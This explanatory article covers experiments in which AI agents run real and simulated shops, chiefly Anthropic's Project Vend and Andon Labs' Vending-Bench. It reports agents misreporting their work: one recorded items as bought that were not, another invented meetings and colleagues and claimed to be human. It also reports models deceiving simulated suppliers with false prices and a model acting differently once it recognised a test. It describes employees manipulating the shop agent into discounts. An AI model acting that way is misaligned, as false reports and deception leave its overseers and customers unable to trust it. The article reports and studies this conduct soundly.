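# Experiments that give AI agents real money, email accounts and shops

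## What are these experiments, and what did the agents have access to?

Since 2025 several organisations have given AI systems real money, email accounts and shops to study what the systems do with them. In one of the best-known experiments, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an employee light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, and soon colleagues were ordering metal cubes too. On the morning of 1 April the model wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to the company's security staff.

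Anthropic had set this up deliberately with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. In the other experiments too, an organiser gives an AI system real access, mostly leaves it alone, and records what happens. The experiments differ in which real things the system can affect. In the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, the systems have their own computers and email accounts. Andon Labs later put other AI systems in charge of a public shop and a café with human staff.

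### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, so that the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Binksmith describes one turn of this loop in *How the AI Village works*. The program sends the model a prompt that describes its situation, lists the available actions and includes the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format with one action, such as typing text, clicking at certain coordinates or posting to the group chat. If the action is a click, the program carries it out on an actual computer, takes a screenshot and includes the screenshot in the next prompt.

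Each action available to an agent is called a tool, and its tools determine what it can do. The shop's agent had tools for searching the web, sending email, taking notes and changing prices at the checkout. It also had a connection to Slack, the office chat service, where it talked to customers. It could not keep its promise to wear a blazer because it had no tool for doing so. But an agent can still cause harm just by sending a message. Models sometimes state false information as fact, which is called hallucination, and for a while the shop's agent told customers to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. Someone who believed the message could have lost money, even though the agent had no tool for moving anyone's funds.

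The system prompt is the set of instructions at the top of the prompt that stays the same from turn to turn. According to the shop's system prompt, the model owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also allowed it to hire Andon Labs' staff, at an hourly fee, for physical work such as restocking.

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A month of running a shop produces far more text than that, so the agent needed notes. In the AI Village, the software prompts each agent after about 40 actions to write down what to keep, then starts a new session from those notes. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes leaves out the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

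The scaffold is everything around the model (the program, instructions, tools and notes). A failure may come from the scaffold and not the model. The same model might run a better shop with a better search tool or a better way of tracking its customers.

### Experiment, simulation, product, accident

In a simulation, another language model writes the suppliers' replies to the agent, and a formula simulates the customers. If the business fails, no one loses any money beyond the cost of computing. Researchers have built many such simulations. *AutoVend* (2026), which itself simulates vending operations, lists Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each cover one online store; E-Commerce Bench, which covers up to four stores sharing a warehouse; and RetailBench, which covers a supermarket.

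A commercial agent may have as much real access as an experimental one, or more, but its user grants that access to get a job done, and the job fails if the agent goes wrong. The organisers of an experiment are paying to find out what happens, so they may let a mistake continue. The AI Village, for example, costs about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, and when its agents drift from their goal, Binksmith and colleagues often leave them alone to see how far they will go.

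Agents can also reach the internet by accident, when a test that was meant to be isolated isn't. This may affect outsiders just as a deliberate experiment may, but nobody has decided beforehand what the agents can access, and quite possibly nobody is watching them. The organiser of a deliberate experiment has made that decision and can be asked to defend it.

These distinctions are less clear in practice, and an experiment's label is a poor guide to how much its agents deal with the real world. Project Vend had a real refrigerator and real customers, but its email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers, and the organisers did not make this apparent to the model. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is named as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, yet its agents think up businesses and try to make a profit from them in the real world.

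### Vending-Bench, the simulation that came first

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. Backlund and Petersson wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep doing a simple job sensibly over a long period. Ordering drinks and setting prices are easy tasks, but doing both consistently for months might not be. They also had a safety motive, because an AI system would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous.

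The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email, and sends instructions to a second agent. The second agent stands in for a human worker, filling the machine, setting the prices and collecting the cash. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. No email leaves the simulation, so if the agent writes to a real wholesaler, a language model looks up facts about the company online and makes up a plausible reply.

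Sales follow a demand model. For each product a language model supplies a normal level of sales, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which is a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. The program then calculates, roughly:

*daily sales = normal sales × price effect × season, weekday and weather × effect of variety*

The simulation adds random noise to the sales figure, rounds it, and caps it at the stock in the machine. A run lasts for 2,000 messages, or until the agent has failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

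Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each and had one person play the same game for five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,217.93. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, and the human made $844.05. Five of the nine models ended, on average, with more than the $500 they had started with. The comparison with the human is loose because only one person played. That person's sales also covered 67 simulated days, compared with an average of 86 for o3-mini, so o3-mini's narrow lead may be partly due to longer play. The models were also erratic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

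Most of the bad runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day. Its order to fill the machine produced an error. A person would have looked again in the afternoon. The agents went off in other directions, and rarely came back:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued to come off its balance, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", and then refused to go on.
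- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had in fact come. It wrote every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini stopped calling its tools in the correct format and typed out descriptions of them instead, for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day a model's context window filled up and the day its sales stopped. The window held 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in most of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average after its window was full, while two models stopped before theirs had filled. The evidence is thin, with only nine models, but it counts against the idea that the agents failed because they had too much text to handle. It is weaker evidence against forgetting as the cause, because old messages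 begin to drop out once the window is full.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the current scores

Andon Labs then moved the test into real offices. By August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven physical machines at AI companies and related firms, with agents deciding on stock, prices and suppliers. It used the experience from those machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but runs for a full simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Results from the two versions cannot be compared because their length and scoring differ.

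When the second version came out in late 2025, the best model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro with $5,478, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. A year later, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads with $16,484.21, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,514.70, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November item by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The lead is not secure, because it is smaller than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs attaches to Astra's average. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year.

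Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth, with $9,628.48. According to 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Still, when a model recognises a simulation, its score reflects both its business skill and its guesses about how it is being tested.

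Higher scores have not meant better conduct, either. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid one supplier, reduced them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were what the old one had charged. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. This rule is sensible because models also often misremember prices. The same email from an agent with a working account would have gone to a person rather than to software.

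### What was real in each experiment

The table compares six experiments, with the original Vending-Bench at the bottom for reference. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices that started with a balance of $1,000. One agent ran the sales and another acted as chief executive. The agents in charge of the public shop and the café are called Luna and Mona, names that also appear in Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company. "Strangers" are people outside the organiser and the host office, and "employees" are people who work for the agent's business.

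| Experiment | Organiser | Dates | Models | Money | Messages to strangers | Online accounts | Physical goods | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs | About a month, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | No | Limited: office Slack and the checkout | Yes | No, but Andon Labs' staff restocked for a fee |
| AI Village | Sage | Since 1 April 2025 | Four at first, now more than 15, from several companies | Limited: donations and merchandise sales | Yes, with approval | Yes | Limited: merchandise through an outside service | No |
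| Newspaper-office kiosk | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Late 2025 | Claude | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Public shop (Luna) | Andon Labs | From 2026 | Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Café (Mona) | Andon Labs | From 2026 | Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Labs | December 2026 | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Yes | Customers, at least | Yes: public websites | Unclear | Unclear |
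| *Vending-Bench* | *Andon Labs* | *February 2025* | *Nine models* | *No* | *No* | *No* | *No* | *No* |

Other organisers have had agents bargain over goods or run a start-up. Even among these six experiments, agents with more money at stake did not always have more contact with outsiders. The first shop handled real cash and tungsten, but nearly everyone it dealt with worked for Anthropic or Andon Labs and knew what it was. The AI Village began with far less money at stake. A week after it started, Binksmith still described access to money as an idea for later in *Introducing the AI Village*. But the Village's agents were already on the open internet, where they could write to people who had never heard of the project.

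## How did the first Project Vend shop work, and why did it lose money?

Andon Labs built the first version of the shop in about three days. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that they reused almost all the code from Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts with real ones. They expected the agent to see which snacks sold, buy more of those, and occasionally try a new one. Anthropic's employees could write to the agent on Slack, and they soon started asking it for things it didn't stock, although the founders hadn't designed the shop to take orders.

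Unlike customers at an ordinary vending machine, who can only pay the listed price or walk away, the shop's customers could chat with the AI agent running it. They could complain about a price, ask for a discount, or mention that a colleague got one. The shop lost much of its money in those conversations.

### From a request to a sale

The organisers called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. Besides telling it to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, Anthropic gave it an email address and the address of a "home office" that held its main stock. Anthropic also told it in the system prompt that each slot in the machine held about 10 products and the storage space about 30 of each, and that it shouldn't order much more than that. The organisers told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

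In a typical special order, an employee asked on Slack for a product, such as a brand of chocolate milk. Claudius searched the web for a supplier, quoted the employee a price, and emailed an order to Andon Labs' staff, who played the part of a wholesaler. The staff brought the goods to the office and put them in the refrigerator. The employee paid at the iPad, where Claudius controlled the prices, or through the payment app Venmo, which the shop began to accept once people were placing orders.

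In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund explained that Claudius's bank account was a number in Andon Labs' database. The number went up when customers paid, but Claudius never held the money itself, and a person reviewed any big purchase before it went through. Claudius kept notes on its balance and the cash it expected, but it was not required to check what an item cost before naming a price until Anthropic added that step in the second phase.

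### Good sourcing, firm refusals

Claudius was good at finding products that people asked for. When someone requested Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also followed an employee's suggestion to take pre-orders for special items, and announced the service on Slack as "Custom Concierge". Pre-orders are a sensible way for a small shop to avoid buying goods that nobody wants.

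The staff started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. Daniel Freeman, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told TIME that employees had tried and failed to buy methamphetamine from it. According to Petersson, Claudius also mostly resisted the old trick of claiming that a kidnapped grandmother would die unless it helped. But when one man said he was very poor and had lost his food stamps, Claudius gave him a free bag of chips.

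Backlund noticed that Claudius usually resisted one or two manipulative messages but always accepted a story that someone built up over ten or more. So the refusals are good evidence mainly about blunt requests for obviously illegal goods. A model that reliably refuses to sell drugs may still grant a discount, because a request for one doesn't look harmful.

### Where the money went

Over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME. The steepest drop came from about 40 tungsten cubes, most of which Claudius sold for less than it had paid because it had quoted prices to customers without looking up the cost.

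The shop also passed up a profitable sale. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The sale would have earned $85 before delivery and labour, or about two fifths of the month's loss.

Claudius rarely adjusted its prices to demand. It watched its stock and reordered when it ran low, but it raised a price because of strong sales only once, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and changed nothing when a customer pointed this out. Anthropic gives no figure for any payments misdirected because of the Venmo account that Claudius hallucinated.

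Claudius also lost money through discounts. Employees talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project as part of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models, told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked. If one employee had a code, another could say it was unfair not to have one too.

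Logan Graham, who leads that team, describes a cruder method in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. One of his staff got $200 out of Claudius by falsely saying that Claudius had already promised a discount. Graham doesn't say when this happened, but if it was in the first month, the lie cost the shop about as much as its entire loss.

Saving money for later was another weak point. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent in one of the real machines (he doesn't say which) tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The order failed because the agent had only about $1,600. It bought three instead and was left with roughly $100.

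### Why the employee discount could not work

Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. One asked whether this was wise, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Some made-up figures show how bad the policy was. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and the shop adds a markup of 30%, so that the price is $13. A sale at full price earns $3, which is a margin of 23% of the price. An employee with the discount pays three quarters of $13, or $9.75. The shop now loses 25 cents on the item, and its margin is about −2.6%. What this does to the business depends on how many customers get the discount:

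| Customers with the discount | Profit on 100 sales (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 × $3.00 = $300.00 |
| 10% | 90 × $3.00 − 10 × $0.25 = $267.50 |
| 99% | 1 × $3.00 − 99 × $0.25 = −$21.75 |

If 10% of customers get the employee discount, the shop gives up about a ninth of its profit, which it might recover if the discount attracts a few more buyers. If 99% get it, the shop loses money, and each extra sale to an employee increases the loss.

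A higher markup would have helped, though not by much. If *m* is the markup, the discounted price covers the cost only when

*0.75 × (1 + m) ≥ 1*

which means a markup of at least one third. Even at 50%, the discount cuts the profit on a $10 item from $5.00 to $1.25, so the shop would have to sell four times as much to employees to earn the same. And all of this leaves out the hourly fee for restocking.

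Discounts for a group normally make sense because they attract people who would otherwise not buy, while everyone else pays full price. At Anthropic's office, almost every customer qualified for the discount. Claudius could have raised all its prices by a third and kept the discount, but those customers would then have paid the old full prices.

### The identity episode of 31 March to 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius's replies turned hostile and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

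Backlund, who was writing to Claudius around this time, remembers a slightly different beginning. Claudius wrote in the style of formal business letters, and he replied in a few words, as people do on Slack. Claudius complained that his manner was unprofessional and tried to end the business relationship with Andon Labs. The two accounts are compatible, but it is unclear whether the invented colleague or the quarrel about tone came first.

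During the night Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It was also talking to customers throughout, including some who had only asked about their orders, and Petersson says Claudius's claims to be human spread from the exchange with Backlund into those chats.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius promised to deliver products in a blazer and tie. TIME quotes a message in which it told an employee that it was at the machine and would stay until 10:30. According to Petersson, it became more insistent when employees objected. It also tried to alert Anthropic's security staff.

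One of the people Claudius was arguing with asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Some suspected that Andon Labs had staged the episode, which Petersson denies. Soon afterwards, Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. It told the baffled employees this, apologised, and went back to selling snacks. Petersson says the episode lasted about 36 hours.

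Anthropic did not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledged that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius that it was using email when the messages went through Slack, but it did not claim that this was the cause. When CBS News later asked where the blazer and tie came from, Graham answered that "we just genuinely don't know".

Petersson, who says he is no great expert on this, speculates that Claudius recovered because the notes of the invented meeting happened to be the right text to cancel the effect of everything before them. This is plausible because an agent reads its own notes as input, and an invented meeting looks the same there as a real one. The same process would also help explain why the error lasted so long, since every message in which Claudius claimed to be human became part of the text from which it produced the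 next. Someone could test the guess by rerunning the conversation without the meeting in the notes.

Backlund sees the same pattern in smaller incidents. Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, it replied that they had only chatted briefly and it would not feel comfortable asking. Claudius had stated a false detail, written more text to fit it, and then made an excuse.

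Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) cites the blazer as an example of AI assistants describing themselves as human, and offers a general theory of why they seem so human. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of which is the helpful assistant that users normally meet. If that is right, it is less surprising that the model could slip into another character. Most shopkeepers in the text that models learn from are people, who can sign contracts and wear ties. The system prompt had also given the model a name and a home office, although it stated plainly that the model was a digital agent. But the theory doesn't explain why this slip began on 31 March, after weeks in which Anthropic reports nothing similar.

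Anthropic worried that an agent's identity crisis could distress customers and co-workers, and that many agents built on similar models might go wrong in the same way and set off a chain of failures. It did not predict that such crises would be common, and one episode would be weak evidence for that.

### What Anthropic blamed

Anthropic attributed most of the business failures to how it had trained and equipped the model. It speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests. Claudius also needed better search tools and software for keeping track of its customers, and Anthropic described learning and memory as "substantial challenges".

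Petersson recalled that he and Backlund had meant the agent to behave like an entrepreneur. If a customer asked for a product, it was supposed to wait and see whether, say, five other people wanted it too. Instead, it acted like a helpful assistant and got whatever anyone asked for.

This explains the discounts and giveaways well, and probably the underpriced cubes. It explains the Irn-Bru badly, because the helpful choice there was also the profitable one and Claudius did not make it. It doesn't fit the Coke Zero well either, because an agent that gives in to everyone would be expected to correct its mistake when a customer pointed it out, and Claudius did not. Better search tools would not obviously have helped in either case, since Claudius had already shown that it could find an unusual drink. Poor commercial judgement seems a likelier cause, and it may be harder to fix with a new tool.

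Claudius may have brought back the discount codes because it lost track of its decision to abolish them, or because it remembered the decision but gave in the next time someone asked. Better notes would help with forgetting, while giving in would call for different training or stricter rules. Anthropic's later experience at least partly supports the second explanation. In December 2025, after supplying better tools and newer models, Anthropic still suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful.

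The customers were also partly to blame. The software developer Simon Willison, in a 2025 blog note on Anthropic's report, wrote that his first thought on reading about the set-up was gullibility. Anthropic's employees were curious about how the model could fail, and they stood to get cheap tungsten. Andon Labs' founders disagree about how much this distorts the result. Petersson thinks that if nobody knew an AI was running a vending machine, the simulation would be a better guide to what happened than the offices of AI companies. Backlund replies that people will try to fool any agent they can chat with. Petersson is probably right about a plain snack machine, but Backlund's point seems stronger here because so much of Claudius's business ran through chat.

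### Does a failed shop suggest that AI managers are coming?

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It still concluded that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", while admitting that this might seem counterintuitive given the results. It argued that better tools and instructions could fix or reduce many of the failures, that models were improving quickly, and that an AI manager would not need to be perfect. In some cases, matching human performance at a lower cost would be enough.

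Losing a fifth of its money in a month does not refute this claim, which is about later agents, but the shop's first month gives it little support. Anthropic had chosen a vending business partly because it is simple, and had reasoned that failure would suggest AI was not yet ready to manage things unsupervised. By that test, AI was not ready in spring 2025. The optimistic part of the argument depends on the faults being fixable, which the first phase did not test.

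The point about cost is also hard to assess because Anthropic did not report what it cost to run the model, what Andon Labs' labour was worth, or how a person would have done in the same shop with the same customers. A person would surely have sold the Irn-Bru, but without a human for comparison it is difficult to tell how much of the $200 loss came from Claudius's bad judgement and how much anyone would have lost to customers looking for free tungsten.

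Running a shop also differs from being a middle manager. Claudius came closest to managing when it told Andon Labs' staff what to stock, and the identity episode grew out of that relationship. Claudius cited a colleague who did not exist, and when a worker corrected it, it threatened to replace the firm. Managers also have to turn people down repeatedly, and Claudius was bad at this. In Anthropic's favour, a middle manager has a boss who can stop a foolish discount, while Claudius had no oversight beyond the check on large purchases.

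Later results are better evidence than the first month. By December 2025, Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, though its agents still needed "a great deal of human support". In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson says that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted whether humans could do much better. His company earns its money by running such tests for AI companies, so he is not a neutral judge.

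The same article describes a less successful trial. Before a conference, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at the magazine *Fortune* send requests to another agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for the people attending. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson said that the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once. That weakness may be tolerable in a vending machine, but it is serious in a middle manager, who spends much of the day handling other people's requests.

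## What made the second version of the shop profitable, and how was it still fooled?

Claudius also had trouble handling many requests at once. Backlund explains in Latent Space's *Reality* that it might have ten conversations open on Slack, and had to jump between half-finished orders whenever a new message arrived. For the second phase, Andon Labs ran several copies of Claudius in parallel, each handling its own conversation. The copies shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

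Anthropic, which reported on this phase in December 2025, also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and gave Claudius new tools and two AI colleagues. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London.

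Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent profits from October onwards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

### What each change contributed

| Change | What it did | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Replaced Sonnet 3.7 with 4.0, then 4.5 | No separate figures |
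| Customer records | Kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | No separate figures |
| Visible purchase costs | Showed Claudius what it had paid for each item in stock | No separate figures |
| Web browser | Let Claudius check prices and delivery times and compare suppliers | Anthropic says the research tools helped a lot |
| Payment links | Let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything | No separate figures |
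| Required checks | Made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting them | Higher prices and more realistic waiting times |
| Merchandise agent | Took over custom clothing and gifts | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| Chief-executive agent | Set targets and ruled on exceptions | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |

Anthropic ranks requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering customers among the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices went up and waits got longer, as one would expect if the checks were working. Anthropic says "bureaucracy matters" because procedures give workers a kind of institutional memory. That seems especially true of a worker that can lose track of last week's decisions. However, higher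 prices can also put buyers off, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sales the shop lost because of them.

The display of purchase costs covered only goods Claudius had already bought, so for a special order, such as a tungsten cube, it had to find the supplier's price before setting its own. Payment links dealt with the risk that a customer would order something odd and then change their mind, leaving the shop with an item nobody else wanted. Even with these tools, Claudius could look up the cost correctly and then give a discount anyway.

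The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Its most popular custom product was an Anthropic stress ball, which earned a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's name on them sold at a 50% loss, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Clothius made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, though this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

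Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because it and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. The products probably helped too, since employees had fewer other places to get a company stress ball than a Coke Zero.

### Why the credit is hard to assign

Anthropic reports no comparison with a similar shop that lacked a particular change, so the contribution of each change can't be measured. It kept altering the system throughout, and says there was no clean break between the two phases. Its chart of the shop's performance marks when some of the changes arrived, but several changes may have come shortly before the same improvement, so the dates alone can't establish which one caused it. For example, the steady profits began in October, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

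The customers changed too. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If 100 people a week ask for a discount and the agent gives in to half of them, it grants 50. If only 20 ask and it gives in at the same rate, it grants 10, which is 80% fewer even though the agent is just as soft as before. Anthropic doesn't report how many people asked, so we can't tell whether the agent became firmer or customers just asked less often.

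Anthropic could have used the new locations for a better test by giving one city a chief-executive agent and another none, then swapping them after a month. The results would still have been noisy. In the simulated shop of Vending-Bench 2, every model gets the same tools and task, yet Andon Labs reports a margin of $2,094 on Claude Opus 5's average of $11,181.87 over five runs. Each real shop amounts to a single run, and its customers remember what worked last time.

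### Seymour Cash's record

Petersson says Andon Labs added a chief executive because Claudius wasn't putting the finances first. This chief executive was a second agent, eventually named Seymour Cash, with very firm instructions to put profit first. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel.

Seymour sounded like a tough boss. In one message it praised Claudius for $408.75 in revenue, banned prices with a margin below 50%, and ended with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." A 50% margin means charging twice what an item cost, so even the old 25% employee discount would leave a profit. In the same message, Seymour miscalculated the gap between the shop's revenue of $2,649.20 and its $15,000 target as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

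According to Anthropic, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

Whether this saved money depends on how much each kind of generosity had cost before. Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be the weekly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour, and assume that the average size of each stayed the same. The shop came out ahead only if

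*0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C*

The left side is what the shop saved on discounts and giveaways, and the right side is the extra it spent on refunds and credits. With made-up weekly costs of $100 for discounts, $40 for giveaways, $30 for refunds and $40 for credits, both sides come to $100, so Seymour makes no net difference. A discount usually gives up only part of the price, while Anthropic counts refunds and credits as entirely lost revenue, so a modest number of refunds and credits can cancel out a large fall in discounts.

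Anthropic doesn't publish the starting amounts, so outsiders can't work out the real balance. Some of the refunds may have been fair, such as those for orders that never came. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it". The figures give little reason to credit Seymour with the profits, though they don't prove that it did harm.

### Why a copy of Claudius made a poor boss

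Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. A second opinion is useful to the extent that the second judge makes different mistakes. Suppose Claudius wrongly accepts 30% of bad requests. If a supervisor also wrongly accepts 30%, but its errors are unrelated to Claudius's, 9% of bad requests get past both. If the supervisor makes exactly the same mistakes, 30% still get through. Seymour had different instructions from Claudius, but both had learned from the same training what counts as a good reason for an exception.

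Seymour also heard about customers mostly from Claudius, who took their side. According to Backlund, Seymour would start strict about margins, and Claudius would reply that this particular customer was in a difficult situation. Seymour would agree to an exception, and after some back and forth the two would hold the same view.

The two agents sometimes talked all night. Staff woke up to long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", full of capital letters and emojis, in which the agents congratulated each other on turning $0 into $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Petersson hypothesizes that when two agents talk for hours, their context windows fill up with each other's messages and both drift back towards being the helpful assistants they were trained to be. The hosts of Latent Space pointed out that Anthropic had seen similar drift in tests where it left two copies of Claude to talk to each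 other, so the shop was probably not the cause. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the nightly talks.

A supervisor built on another company's model might have helped, since it would probably have made fewer of the same mistakes as the shop's agent. A fixed rule in the checkout software that blocked any price below cost would have been cheaper, and no one could have persuaded it to make an exception. It would also have blocked the occasional sensible exception, such as clearing out old stock.

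Andon Labs kept the idea of a boss in its later businesses, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Backlund says that newer models also divide the work better in the original shop. Seymour takes on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests and is less likely to quote prices that are too low. They still sometimes fail to coordinate. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and saw the message only after the order had gone through. Seymour replied that this was the third time, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

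### The onion contract

According to Anthropic, a product engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for a large batch of onions to be bought in January. Both agents were in favour. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions in January from a supplier rather than the shop, at whatever they cost then, and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and $0.65 a pound.

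| January price per pound | Engineer pays the supplier | Settlement | Engineer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays the engineer $60 | $260 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays the engineer $260 | $260 |

The engineer pays $260 whatever onions cost in January, so the shop takes on all the price risk. If *p* is the January price, the shop gains 400 × (0.65 − *p*) dollars. The most it can make is $260, if onions become free, while its possible loss has no upper limit. If the price doubled to $1.30, the shop would lose $260, more than it had lost in its whole first month. A trader taking this risk would normally charge for it or buy the onions in advance, but Seymour's terms included neither. Seymour had also taken the $0.65 from the middle of one supplier's price range at the time, not from a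 forecast for January.

Another employee then pointed out that the deal would break the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour cancelled it, apologising for "the initial overreach". A futures contract fixes a price now for goods to be delivered later, and people often trade such contracts to bet on prices without wanting the goods. American onion growers came to hate this trade. According to Financial History (2021), their association lobbied for a bill sponsored by Gerald Ford, then a Michigan congressman, and told its members that abolishing onion futures was the only remedy for the trade's "evils".

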